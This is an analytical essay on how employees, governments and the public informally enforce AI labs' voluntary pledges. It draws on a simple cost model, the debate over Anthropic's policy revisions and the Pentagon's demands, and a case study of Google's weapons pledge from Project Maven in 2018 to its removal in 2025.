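# Employees, governments and the public as informal enforcers of AI lab pledges

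## What informal enforcement is and how it could keep a pledge alive

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have made many public promises. Some rule out a use, such as weapons, while others commit a lab to test its models before release or to pause if its safeguards fall behind. A pledge is a promise of this kind that no court will enforce. The White House collected one set of pledges from leading labs in July 2023, and an AI safety summit in Seoul produced another in 2024. Several labs also publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examined all of these and found that no institution can use them to make a lab change, delay or withdraw a release.

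When a lab breaks a pledge, engineers may resign, a government agency may take its business elsewhere, and newspapers may run the story for a week. An audience is a group that cares whether a lab keeps its pledge, and an informal enforcer is an audience that can penalize a breach without having a legal right to make the lab keep its pledge. The term "audience" comes from the study of international crises. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled the "audience costs" that leaders incur when they back down from a public confrontation. These costs rise the longer the confrontation lasts. Later political scientists have doubted that publics punish retreats as reliably as the theory requires, and the same doubt applies to AI pledges.

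### Why a lab promises and later wants out

A lab can make a promise in good faith and later find that keeping it is no longer the best choice. Economists call this time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in 1977, and *Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) explains it with houses on a floodplain. A government that wants nobody to build there is right to announce that flood victims will get no relief. But after a flood, with the ruined houses on television, refusing relief is very hard, and the government pays. People can foresee this, so the announcement deters few of them from building.

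Someone can break a promise without having been dishonest or changing their mind about what they want. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) on Kydland and Prescott's award explains that the situation changes instead. Before the promise, policymakers can still influence what people expect, and afterwards people have already acted on it. In one of the laureates' examples, which is close to a lab's position, a government promises a tax cut to attract investment, but once the factories are built, it can withdraw the cut and collect the revenue.

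Suppose a lab promises to do no military work. The promise helps it hire engineers who would otherwise have gone to a rival, and it reassures customers and legislators. Five years later, the engineers have settled in, the customers have built products on the lab's models, and a defence ministry offers a large contract. The lab has already received much of the promise's benefit and now faces mainly the cost of keeping it. Competition adds to that cost, since rivals can undercut a lab that spends money on safety, and once one lab weakens its standards, the others have a market reason to follow, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues.

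A binding rule would solve the problem, but a lab that makes a voluntary pledge has not accepted one, which leaves reputation as the alternative. Buol and Vaughan noted that an official with a record of following through can persuade people to take a warning seriously even with no rule behind it. They also gave the case for discretion, which is most valuable when the future is hard to predict, as it is with AI. A lab may discover that an old promise was a mistake, and informal enforcement could still hold the lab to it.

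### Who can make a breach costly

Staff can resign, refuse to work on a project, sign open letters, or warn off people the lab hopes to hire. The economist Albert Hirschman sorted such responses into exit, which means leaving an organisation, and voice, which means staying and objecting. Managers can learn what is wrong from staff who object, but a resignation alone shows only that there is a problem. Exit can also weaken voice, because the employees who care most about a pledge are often the first to leave over it, and the lab then has a quieter workforce without its best-informed critics. But managers can easily ignore objections from people who could never leave.

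Employee pressure hurts a lab more when the staff are hard to replace. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) attributed the early successes of AI researchers' activism to a shared culture and the shortage of people with their skills. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's lab DeepMind, said in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power" for that reason. A small British survey from the same period suggested that 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of tech workers generally. Non-disclosure agreements weakened employees' influence by limiting what they could say in public, even after leaving. Scientists outside an organisation can apply similar pressure. In April 2018, fifty researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean technical university, over a research centre that they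 believed was working with an arms company on autonomous weapons. KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons.

Governments can threaten regulation, buy from a competitor, or criticize a lab publicly. The threat of a law can influence a lab even if the law never passes, but only while the lab thinks it might pass. Governments are also large customers, and what they want may conflict with a pledge, as it did when the Pentagon pressured Anthropic in 2026.

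The public can stop using a product, spread bad news about it, and complain to politicians. Belfield expected this to matter more for Google, which needs millions of people to use its services, than for Palantir, a data-analysis company with fewer, larger clients. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives two cases in which publicity worked. In 2024 Google's AI search summaries recommended glue as a pizza ingredient, screenshots spread, and Google adjusted the feature. In 2019 the *Guardian* reported that Apple's contractors were listening to private recordings from the voice assistant Siri, and Apple apologised and began asking users for permission first. Both faults affected users directly. A pledge about weapons mostly protects other people, so a user who quits over a breach gives up a useful product and gets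 little back. The public is therefore probably a weaker enforcer of such pledges than these two cases suggest.

### A simple cost model

Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, described what holds a promise together when no third party can judge or punish a violation. Each side compares what it would gain by violating the agreement with the future benefits it would lose once the other side found out and walked away. The agreement lasts only as long as both sides think they are better off inside it. The same comparison works for a lab and its audiences, with one addition for the case in which somebody wants the pledge broken. A lab keeps its pledge while

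d × r × C ≥ G + K

Here d is the chance that an audience notices a breach, r is the chance that it then responds, and C is the loss to the lab if it does. G is what the lab gains by breaking the pledge, and K is the penalty that another audience imposes on the lab for keeping it. The figures below are invented, only to show how the parts interact.

| Situation | d | r | C | Expected loss from a breach | G | K | Result |
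|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert audience, modest temptation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 0 | Kept |
| Audience responds less, temptation grows | 0.8 | 0.2 | 100 | 16 | 60 | 0 | Broken |
| Alert audience, mild pressure to break the pledge | 0.8 | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 10 | Kept |
| Alert audience, strong pressure to break the pledge | 0.8 | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 30 | Broken |

Between the first row and the second, r falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the gain rises from 20 to 60. Either change alone would make breaking the pledge worthwhile. If the gain stayed at 20, the fall in r would cut the expected loss to 16, which is less than the gain. If r stayed at 0.5, the gain of 60 would exceed the expected loss of 40. In the last two rows, the original audience is as watchful and as angry as in the first, but the lab still does better by breaking the pledge once K passes 20, because someone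 else has made keeping it harmful to the lab.

Attention is d × r, the probability that an audience notices a breach and acts on it. Leverage is the size of C compared with G, and it limits what attention can achieve. If d is 0.8 and C is 100, even an audience certain to respond creates an expected loss of only 80, so a lab that stands to gain 90 will still break the pledge.

C includes only the lab's own loss, which can differ greatly from the harm the breach does to others. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, made this point about treaties. To deter a violation, a punishment must make the violator lose at least as much as it would gain, regardless of how much the other party suffered. For example, a lab may lose a research team over a trivial breach that embarrasses its best engineers, but lose nothing over one that puts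 millions of people at slight risk.

The model treats a lab as a single calculating person, but a company is made up of many people, and some managers would keep a promise at a loss because they believe in it. The model also takes d and r as given, although a lab can influence both. Vague wording makes a breach hard to identify, which is one reason *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) calls for clearly defined commitments that outsiders can verify. A lab can also retreat from a pledge in small steps. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports growing concern among safety researchers that developers have quietly raised the level of risk at which safeguards apply, and have released models without publishing safety evaluations. Each such step is harder to notice than an open repudiation and gives people less to be angry about, so a lab may abandon most of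 a pledge without provoking the response that would have protected it.

### Fading attention and a changing audience

An audience can stop protecting a pledge because it no longer checks whether the pledge is being kept. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues showed how this could happen without ill will on anyone's part. They simulated AI developers, who could make safe or unsafe products, and users, who could adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow a free news source no better than a coin toss, or pay for a more reliable one. When reliable news was accurate and cheap enough, and safety did not cost developers too much, it drove unsafe products out. With nearly all products safe, users had little reason to keep paying for news and gradually went back to adopting everything. Unsafe developers then returned to exploit them, reliable news became worth its price again, and the cycle restarted.

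For pledges, this means that if a lab keeps its word for years, people may become less vigilant, which would weaken the lab's reason to keep it. The cycle also depends on enough good conduct at the start. In one version of the simulation, about 39 percent of the starting populations ended up with every developer unsafe and no user adopting anything. In another version, where people occasionally tried a different strategy at random, the population escaped that state.

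The makeup of the audience can also change, so that the people who would have objected are replaced by people who want something else. Hiring can do this to a workforce, an election to a government, and a share sale to a company's owners. Belfield raised this possibility for AI staff in 2020. They had been a small community with strong shared norms, whose members had attended the same conferences for years, and it was unclear whether a much larger intake would adopt those norms. University courses in AI ethics might instead have made the newcomers more engaged.

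In the model, r can fall either because attention has faded or because the audience's makeup has changed, so the two are easy to confuse. Publicity helps to tell them apart. If attention has merely faded, a leaked memo or a front-page story should bring the objections back. If the makeup has changed, people will read the story and be indifferent or approve, and some may begin to penalise the lab for keeping the pledge, which raises K. An audience can also stay attentive and keep its views but lose its power. When a lab has plenty of qualified applicants, resignations hurt it less and C falls, however many people sign a protest letter.

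### What counts as evidence

A pledge may last for years only because the lab never had a reason to break it, so its survival doesn't prove that anybody enforced it. Downs and colleagues raised this problem in research on treaties. Other scholars had found that states usually comply with their treaties despite little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues answered that states choose which treaties to sign, and that most treaties ask for only modest departures from what the signatories would have done anyway. They compared the mistake to that of a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because orchestras in a district that cut them by three-quarters play no more wrong notes at concerts than other orchestras do, when the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces.

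Their remedy was to look at the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it moves the parties from what they would have done without it. In their example, two states each begin with tariffs of 100 percent. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, but a treaty that cuts them by more than about 37 percent would collapse even under the threat of permanent retaliation. A shallow AI pledge is like the 5 percent treaty. With G close to zero, the inequality holds even if the audience isn't watching.

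Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, found a similar boundary in a model of an AI race. A developer who skips precautions moves faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If skipping them makes a developer one and a half times as fast, their formulas imply that private and common interests conflict only when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, developers take precautions out of self-interest, and a pledge to do so changes nothing. Within it, pledges improved safety, but the model also slowed down any developer who pledged and then skipped precautions, with the penalty imposed by either the partner it had deceived or an outside institution. A wave of resignations might slow a real lab in that way, but a bad headline probably would not.

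The informative cases are those where a lab had something to gain from breaking its pledge, such as a contract on offer or a rival about to release first. The best evidence from these cases comes from comparing times or labs with similar temptations but different audiences, and from records of managers considering how people would react. A lab may break a pledge because its audience went quiet or because the gain came to outweigh anything the audience could do, and only the first reflects a failure of the audience's attention.

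Successful deterrence is also hard to detect. When it works perfectly, managers who expect a revolt never propose the contract, nobody writes an open letter, and the record looks the same as that of a lab that was never tempted. Even when pressure is visible, its effect can be unclear. KAIST answered the boycott quickly, but the fifty researchers may have stopped a weapons project or may only have drawn a denial from a university that had never planned one.

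## Four views of what outside pressure can do

Well-informed people disagree about what informal enforcement can achieve, because the record is ambiguous. Some think it works, because labs struggle to replace their staff and can't afford to lose their customers. Others think it only postpones a breach, and want legislation. Several officials and legal scholars object that staff, users and executives have no special claim to be right, especially against an elected government. Some people who write or study the labs' policies fear that punishing every revision will lead labs to promise and admit very little. Many people hold more than one of these views.

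### Pressure works because labs need their staff and users

Belfield made the most careful case for employee power. He wrote soon after staff protests led Google to give up a Pentagon contract, and he wanted to know whether such successes would last. His paper opens with Hassabis's remark that "the best thing AI researchers can do is vote with their feet", by which he meant refusing to work with companies whose results they disagree with. As the head of a lab, Hassabis had reason to play down his employees' power, so his remark is better evidence of it than a protest organiser's would be.

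Belfield analysed researchers both as experts and as workers. As experts they form an epistemic community, a network of specialists who share beliefs about how their subject works and want similar policies. Nuclear scientists and strategists played this role in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Belfield judged AI researchers against five conditions that the political scientist Mai'a Cross had identified as helping such a group persuade people in power.

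| What helps experts persuade | AI researchers in 2020 | Belfield's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and prominent | Yes, it was new, complex and political | Novelty fades, but complexity and prominence remain |
| They have access to decision-makers | Good access to companies and governments | Continues |
| The field has respected data, and their aims fit existing institutions | Yes, for example data on biased or mistaken systems | Continues, but data on harm from autonomous weapons will be missing until armies use them |
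| They act early, or while the debate is still technical | Yes, they had helped set its terms since 2015 | The terms harden, so experts must influence later stages |
| They are credible, and more united than their opponents | Fairly united | Credibility continues, but unity is uncertain, especially on military work |

Workers persuade managers through their bargaining power, which depends on how much harm they can cause if the two sides fail to agree, and on how much of that harm they can bear themselves. Belfield took five factors that affect this power from Dau-Schmidt and Ellis's research on unions.

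| What helps workers bargain | AI researchers in 2020 | Belfield's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Favourable, because services need constant upkeep and consumers can turn against them | Little change |
| The structure of bargaining | Unfavourable, with few unions and many non-disclosure agreements | Mostly continues |
| How the organisation produces its work | Favourable, because it depends on skilled people who are hard to replace | Continues, unless labs move from research to routine implementation |
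| The job market | Favourable, because demand for talent exceeds supply | Uncertain |
| Commitment to acting together | Fairly strong | Uncertain |

Upkeep matters because managers can't stockpile a service before a strike the way a car maker can stockpile cars. A search engine needs engineers every day to keep it running.

Belfield expected these advantages largely to persist, but was unsure whether a bigger workforce would stay united and whether demand for talent would grow as quickly as supply. Nobody had measured that supply well, and estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000. Governments were paying to train more, who would join the workforce in the mid-2020s because a doctorate in machine learning takes about four years in Britain and six in the United States.

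He also suggested that staff could hold a veto. For American labs to take up work on autonomous weapons, the government, the managers and the employees all had to agree, and the first two seem to have planned without considering the employees. But this veto works only inside one company. If the Pentagon can buy a similar model elsewhere, Google's engineers can keep Google out of a project, which may protect its pledge, but the work can still go ahead.

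Six years later, the top of the job market still looks much as Belfield described it. In June 2026 Google's shares fell by as much as 7 percent in a day after two prominent researchers, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, left the company. Semafor's *DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis says Google's still winning AI talent* reported the fall and quoted Hassabis calling the job market "ferociously competitive". Losing the right people can clearly hurt a lab. But Semafor described employers competing for talent, and investors' alarm over two prominent researchers is little evidence of what several hundred ordinary engineers could do by resigning over a pledge.

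Later observations lend some support to Belfield's doubt about unity. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025), which builds on his work, reports that resistance among AI workers seems to have lessened, and that large AI companies were taking on more military work with less objection from staff. Reis acknowledged that the evidence for this was thin. If it is right, researchers may still have leverage but no longer be interested in using it.

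Reis nonetheless wanted to rely more on workers, because governments have their own reasons to leave AI companies alone. States gain power abroad through the companies they host. According to one account Reis drew on, the United States preferred to privatise the internet and exploit its reach for surveillance rather than join other countries in regulating it. A government that sees AI the same way will be slow to pass the laws that critics of informal enforcement want.

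The argument for user power is less developed. Belfield treated consumer sentiment as part of a single factor, and wrote that tech workers are skilled at attracting press coverage and public support. In his account, users matter mostly because staff can mobilise them, so the public's influence may depend on someone inside the company speaking up first.

### Pressure only buys time, so law is needed

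Some of the Google employees who had just pressured the company successfully were among the first to complain of the limits of pressure. In August 2018, months after staff won their fight over the Pentagon contract, the press revealed that Google was developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Two employees circulated a list of demands with an email, which BuzzFeed News published in *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company's Secret, Censored Search Engine*. They wrote that staff campaigns against one project after another "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions" and called the approach "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

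They objected that managers can start a new project whenever they like, while employees must build a new campaign each time, with the same volunteers and the same risk to their careers. They also said the approach "assumes employees know about a project to begin with". Most of Google's staff had learned of Dragonfly from news reports, because managers had blocked access to its code in a company that normally let engineers read almost everything. In the cost model's terms, the company had lowered d, the chance that anyone notices a breach.

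Google had published AI principles that June, but work on Dragonfly had continued. More than 1,400 employees signed the letter. They asked for a review body that included ordinary staff, ombudspeople, enough information to choose what they worked on, and published ethical assessments of disputed projects, none of which required legislation. Quartz (2026) reported that in April 2026 Google employees were again asking for a standing ethics board that included staff, which suggests that winning individual disputes had not given them a lasting say.

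Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley reached a harsher conclusion from a much stronger position. They had sat on the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, which had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had given their boards unusual discretion to counterbalance the pressure to maximise profit, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, but he was back within days, and Toner and McCauley left.

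They wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that they had once believed OpenAI could govern itself, but now thought that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", as Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) reported. They wanted governments to build effective regulation at once. If directors with legal authority over a company could not hold it to its mission, a petition is unlikely to. The argument rests on one company, though, and on a fight that both women had lost. That fight was also about whether the board could trust Altman, and a lab might find it easier to keep a clear promise about testing or weapons than to settle a dispute over its chief executive's candour.

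Helen Toner told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that her time on the board had shown her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line" (Toner 2024, *Written testimony of Helen Toner*). She said even well-meaning companies give way because they must raise billions of dollars and beat their competitors to market, so in some of them the launch date determines how much safety work a team can do beforehand. She added that competition for researchers, who want to join the most exciting lab, also pushes companies to go faster, whereas Belfield saw the scarcity of researchers as a source of restraint. Which effect is larger depends on what researchers want from an employer.

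Toner asked Congress to make developers disclose their safety testing and real-world incidents, to license independent auditors, to protect whistleblowers, and to clarify who is liable when AI causes harm. Much of this would help informal enforcers as well as regulators. Disclosure and audits would make outsiders more likely to notice a breach, and whistleblower protection would make it safer for staff to report one. Toner and McCauley also warned that leading companies might shape the rules to shut out smaller competitors. Legislators also need attentive voters, and can lose interest in AI as easily as journalists can.

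At a U.S. Senate hearing, one senator praised the White House commitments of 2023 but also called them unspecific and unenforceable. People also disagree about whether such pledges make a law more likely. In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) argued that they make one less likely, because people who feel protected stop demanding protection. If the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's limits on military use, he wrote, no legislator would have called a hearing and voters would have learned nothing about the government's plans. As a precedent, he cited the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which Congress passed after investigators exposed domestic spying and the public was outraged.

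The history of frontier safety frameworks counts against Gantt's view. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, notes that these voluntary policies became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Gantt may still be right about a pledge that nobody sees in operation, such as a clause in a classified contract. But a published framework that a dozen companies have adopted gives legislators something to copy and makes it awkward for the industry to call the same measures impossible.

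### An audience has no special claim to be right

In early 2026, officials and scholars questioned whether a lab ought to keep its pledge, which everyone discussed so far takes for granted. The Pentagon was demanding the right to put Anthropic's models to any lawful use, while the company insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made the official case to reporters in February. He argued that Congress writes the laws, agencies write regulations under them, and the military complies. No company, he said, should "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He did not reject safeguards, but he wanted them "tuned for military applications". On his account,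 the lab's promise interfered with the democratic process that the government was defending.

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, made a better argument than the general appeal to elections. He argued that limits on weapons are harder to apply than they sound. An officer might park an aircraft carrier off the coast of a country that considers the United States hostile and protect it with an autonomous system. Somebody must then decide whether that counts as defence and what "autonomous" means. A company that both writes and interprets the limit is making military policy case by case. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, an essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted Luckey with approval and applied his argument to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who would be deciding how the armed forces may act although nobody elected him and the public can't remove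 him.

Thompson's own argument was about power. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasoned that if AI matters that much, no government will let a private company decide how to use it, and a lab that tries will face destruction or a change of leadership. His argument implies that K, the penalty for keeping a pledge, will rise as models improve. Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, replied that predictable conduct can still be unacceptable. He also doubted the government's motive, because a government that feared private superweapons would regulate the whole industry, and this one had singled out one company in a contract dispute.

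The law professor Alan Rozenshtein raised the democratic objection in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), arguing that a manufacturer that sells the air force an F-35 shouldn't choose the jet's missions. A company may decline to sell and lose the business, but he thought the Pentagon's threat to cut Anthropic off from military contractors went far beyond that. He also distrusted the administration, so he asked readers to imagine a different president in 2029 and an AI company that refuses to support asylum processing or the enforcement of civil rights. People who cheered Anthropic's limits might then want the government to prevail. Rozenshtein favored legislation because the Pentagon can get around one company's limits by buying from another, and only a statute outlasts a change of supplier or president.

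Wiblin accepted that elected leaders should decide questions of national security, but he denied that democracy obliges anyone to supply whatever the government wants on the government's terms. He also cited a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies' restrictions on military use of their tools as to say that the military should use them however it liked. A poll isn't a mandate, and people can answer one without giving anything up, but this one does show that the elected government and the public are different audiences and may want opposite things from a lab.

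Employees have no better claim to speak for everyone. Labs pay them partly in shares, and Belfield cited packages of $300,000 to $500,000 in salary and stock for specialists with little industry experience. An engineer who owns part of the company gains when it wins a contract that its pledge forbids. That gives the workforce a reason to stay quiet, though it doesn't make an engineer's objections insincere, and objections deserve more credit when the people making them have something to lose. Gantt expected a share sale to bring similar pressure from outside. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026, and he thought directors with a duty to those shareholders would struggle to defend a costly limit.

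The political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas made a related complaint about OpenAI's directors in IAI's *We need to democratize AI*. Four board members had dismissed Altman with little explanation, and the two scholars wanted corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity's interests. One can also ask whether fifty scientists who organise a boycott, or a thousand employees who happen to sign a letter, represent those interests.

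The objection applies to fewer pledges than its supporters sometimes suggest. It is strong against a pledge that restricts what an elected government may do with a product it has bought, but weak against a promise to test a model before release, because keeping that promise takes no decision away from voters. Even for military pledges, the objection concerns who should set the limits. Gantt, for example, thought that Anthropic's limits were correct but that Anthropic should not be the one to set them.

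### Labs need room to change their minds

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy that ended its pause commitment in February 2026. Karnofsky (2026) spent much of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defending that decision, but he also made a general case against punishing companies for revising their promises.

Karnofsky started from the difficulty of writing good commitments in a field that changes quickly. A rigid promise makes it harder for a company to do wrong later if its writers predicted the future correctly, but harder to do right if they didn't. In the second case, staff spend their time on measures that do little for safety, or follow the wording while ignoring the purpose, and colleagues burdened by this come to resent safety work in general. Karnofsky wanted to reduce risk as much as possible for a given amount of commercial harm, and thought that strict promises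 often did too much commercial harm for the risk they reduced.

Punishment also affects what a lab promises next. Karnofsky wrote that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had expected people to treat later changes as dishonourable. He worried that companies would become afraid to admit mistakes, and he asked outsiders to judge each change on its merits. He wanted it to be hard "to change good policies for bad reasons" but easier to make other changes.

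Williams and Freund, who study AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, argued that a lab has a reason not to declare a model dangerous if doing so would force it to take expensive precautions. They would rather a company admit what it won't do than keep a promise on paper while finding a way around it.

The cost model can illustrate this worry, again with invented figures. Suppose an audience has a 0.5 chance of reacting to a retreat it notices, and a reaction means a loss of 100 for the lab. If the lab announces the retreat, everyone notices and its expected loss is 50. If it retreats quietly and outsiders have a 0.3 chance of noticing, its expected loss is 15. An audience that wants labs to be open about retreats must therefore punish open revisions less than hidden ones, or become much better at detecting the hidden ones.

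Karnofsky's position nevertheless depends on informal enforcement. He expected safety policies to work because a company would find it embarrassing to miss a standard it had set for itself. He credited Anthropic's policy with making its models harder to trick into helping with certain weapons, and believed the company would not have managed this without a policy of this kind. He was judging his own employer, but the mechanism is plausible, and it depends on outsiders minding when the company falls short. Karnofsky accepted this, and said he did not want people to shrug off every revision.

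Judging revisions on their merits is also hard, because the lab knows far more than its critics about what its models can do and what a safeguard costs. Williams and Freund first disliked Anthropic's changes and warmed to them after closer study, which few customers or legislators will do. Checking whether a lab did what it said is a crude test, but almost anyone can apply it. A good argument for the new policy also does little for people who joined the lab, or defended it publicly, because of the old one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, opened his response, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, with the broken commitments and left the merits of the new policy for a separate post. Williams and Freund, though sympathetic, saw the same loss of trust and worried that other labs would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

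### The questions that divide the views

Six questions separate these positions. The first five are mostly about facts.

- Does leverage last? Belfield expected scarce talent to keep employees powerful. If he was right, a workforce that has once defended a pledge should be able to do so again when a larger contract comes along. If labs can hire around the objectors, the early victories belonged to an unusual job market.

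- Does the audience want the pledge kept? Powerful employees protect a promise only if they care about it. They may prefer the contract, their shares or their chief executive, and then their leverage works against the pledge or not at all.

- Does a new government keep asking? A lab may make a promise to please one administration and find that the next has no interest in it. Supporters of legislation expect the promise to decay at that point. It would count against them if labs carried on because customers or staff still cared.

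- Does anyone act on a visible breach? Secrecy explains many failures of enforcement, including the one that Google's organisers complained about. A missed public deadline removes that excuse, since anyone with a calendar can see it. If nothing happens to the labs that miss one, the weakness lies in people's willingness to respond, and more transparency won't be enough to cure it.

- Which audience wins when they conflict? Thompson expected the state to prevail, because it has the most force. Belfield's veto argument implies that staff can at least keep their own employer out of a project. A lab caught between the two has to decide whose anger would cost it more, and users may tip the balance.

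- Should audiences enforce a pledge as written? Facts can settle only part of this one. If labs that suffer for revising a promise go on to make vaguer ones, Karnofsky's warning gains support. If labs that revise without suffering go on to revise again, his critics gain more. Even then, people would still disagree about how much a company owes to those who believed it the first time.

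## Google's staff and the pledge against weapons work, 2018 to 2026

Google's staff have fought management over military AI twice, winning in 2018 and losing in 2026, so the company is a good test of whether employees keep their power over a pledge. The 2026 loss went against Belfield's expectation that they would stay powerful because talent was scarce.

### Project Maven and the list of excluded uses

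Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. Opposition grew inside the company after an engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, drew attention to the work in an internal blog post, according to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*. Many engineers feared that the military would use the software to select people to kill. In April 2018 they petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* reports that more than 4,000 employees signed. Dozens resigned the following month, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), though later accounts mention only several.

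Google then announced that it would not renew the contract. On 7 June Pichai published a set of AI principles, with four kinds of technology that the company would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks"
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
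- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions, according to Coldewey's *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons* (2018). Kelleher immediately pointed out that Pichai had not explained which weapons have injury as their principal purpose, or whose norms counted. Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

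The staff had won a lot, but it cost Google little. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* values the Maven contract at a few million dollars. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $31.1 billion in the first three months of 2018 (Alphabet, 2019). Palantir took over the work, so Maven went on without Google.

Later that year Google withdrew from the bidding for a much larger Pentagon contract, worth $10 billion. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) attributes the withdrawal to the new principles. Google said at the time that it also lacked some of the government certifications the work required, so the pledge may not have been the only obstacle.

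### Selling to armies while the pledge stood

The principles still allowed Google to sell widely to military customers. Under Google's guidance, which was still online in April 2024, reviewers were to consider whether the company was providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer, or developing something custom. Cloud computing is a general-purpose tool, even when the customer is a military. Google and Amazon sell cloud services to Israel's government and military under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract. In December 2022 Google also won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud programme.

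Google fired 50 people after employees held sit-ins against Nimbus in 2024, according to No Tech for Apartheid's *Google Goes Mask-Off* (2025), a statement by workers campaigning against the contract. The following month nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to drop its military customers, but Google kept the contracts. TIME, which saw the letter, reported that the signers considered the contracts a violation of Google's own AI rules. The signers made up about 5 percent of the lab's staff, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*.

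Outsiders could not settle whether the signers were right, because that depended on wording that Google had written and only Google could interpret. The company could answer that a data centre's principal purpose is not to injure anyone, whatever a particular customer does with it.

### Google removes the list

On 4 February 2025 Google published a new version of the principles that no longer excluded weapons or surveillance. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post quoted in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). They described a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win, and argued that companies and governments with democratic values should therefore work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

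A company that expects authoritarian states to arm themselves with AI may sincerely conclude that its old promise was a mistake. But that argument supports dropping the weapons clause better than it supports dropping the surveillance clause, which excluded only surveillance that broke accepted norms. A democracy shouldn't need such surveillance to lead the competition.

The change also came two weeks after Donald Trump took office. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a response from the privacy watchdog EPIC, pointed out that it followed Trump's quick revocation of the previous president's order on AI safety. No Tech for Apartheid thought Google was positioning itself for military contracts. Neither group could show why Google's managers had made the change or get them to restore the pledge.

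Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind until 2026, said Hassabis later told staff that nothing had changed about the principles. Turner objected that Google now seemed to decide each case by asking whether the benefits substantially outweighed the harms. The 2018 principles had applied that test only to the first of the four categories, and had excluded weapons whatever the benefits. If Google can weigh the benefits of each weapons contract, it no longer has a pledge against weapons work.

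The list had lasted six years and eight months, but that is weak evidence that anyone was enforcing it. For most of that time, Google could sell general-purpose services to armed forces without breaking the pledge by its own reading, so keeping it required little sacrifice. The known sacrifices, Maven and the $10 billion bid, both date from 2018, around the time of the protest. By 2024, staff were alleging violations without success.

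Managers may also have turned down weapons work without outsiders hearing about it, and one such case later came to light. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones, although it had been advancing. The company cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web reported that, according to records seen by Bloomberg, the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Google was still refusing some weapons work a year after it dropped its pledge against it. This suggests that internal reviewers, or the managers who listened to them, had been responsible for at least part of the restraint that outsiders credited to the pledge.

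### The classified contract of April 2026

By early 2026 Google's Gemini models were running on the Pentagon's unclassified systems. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models on classified systems as well, and was threatening Anthropic for refusing.

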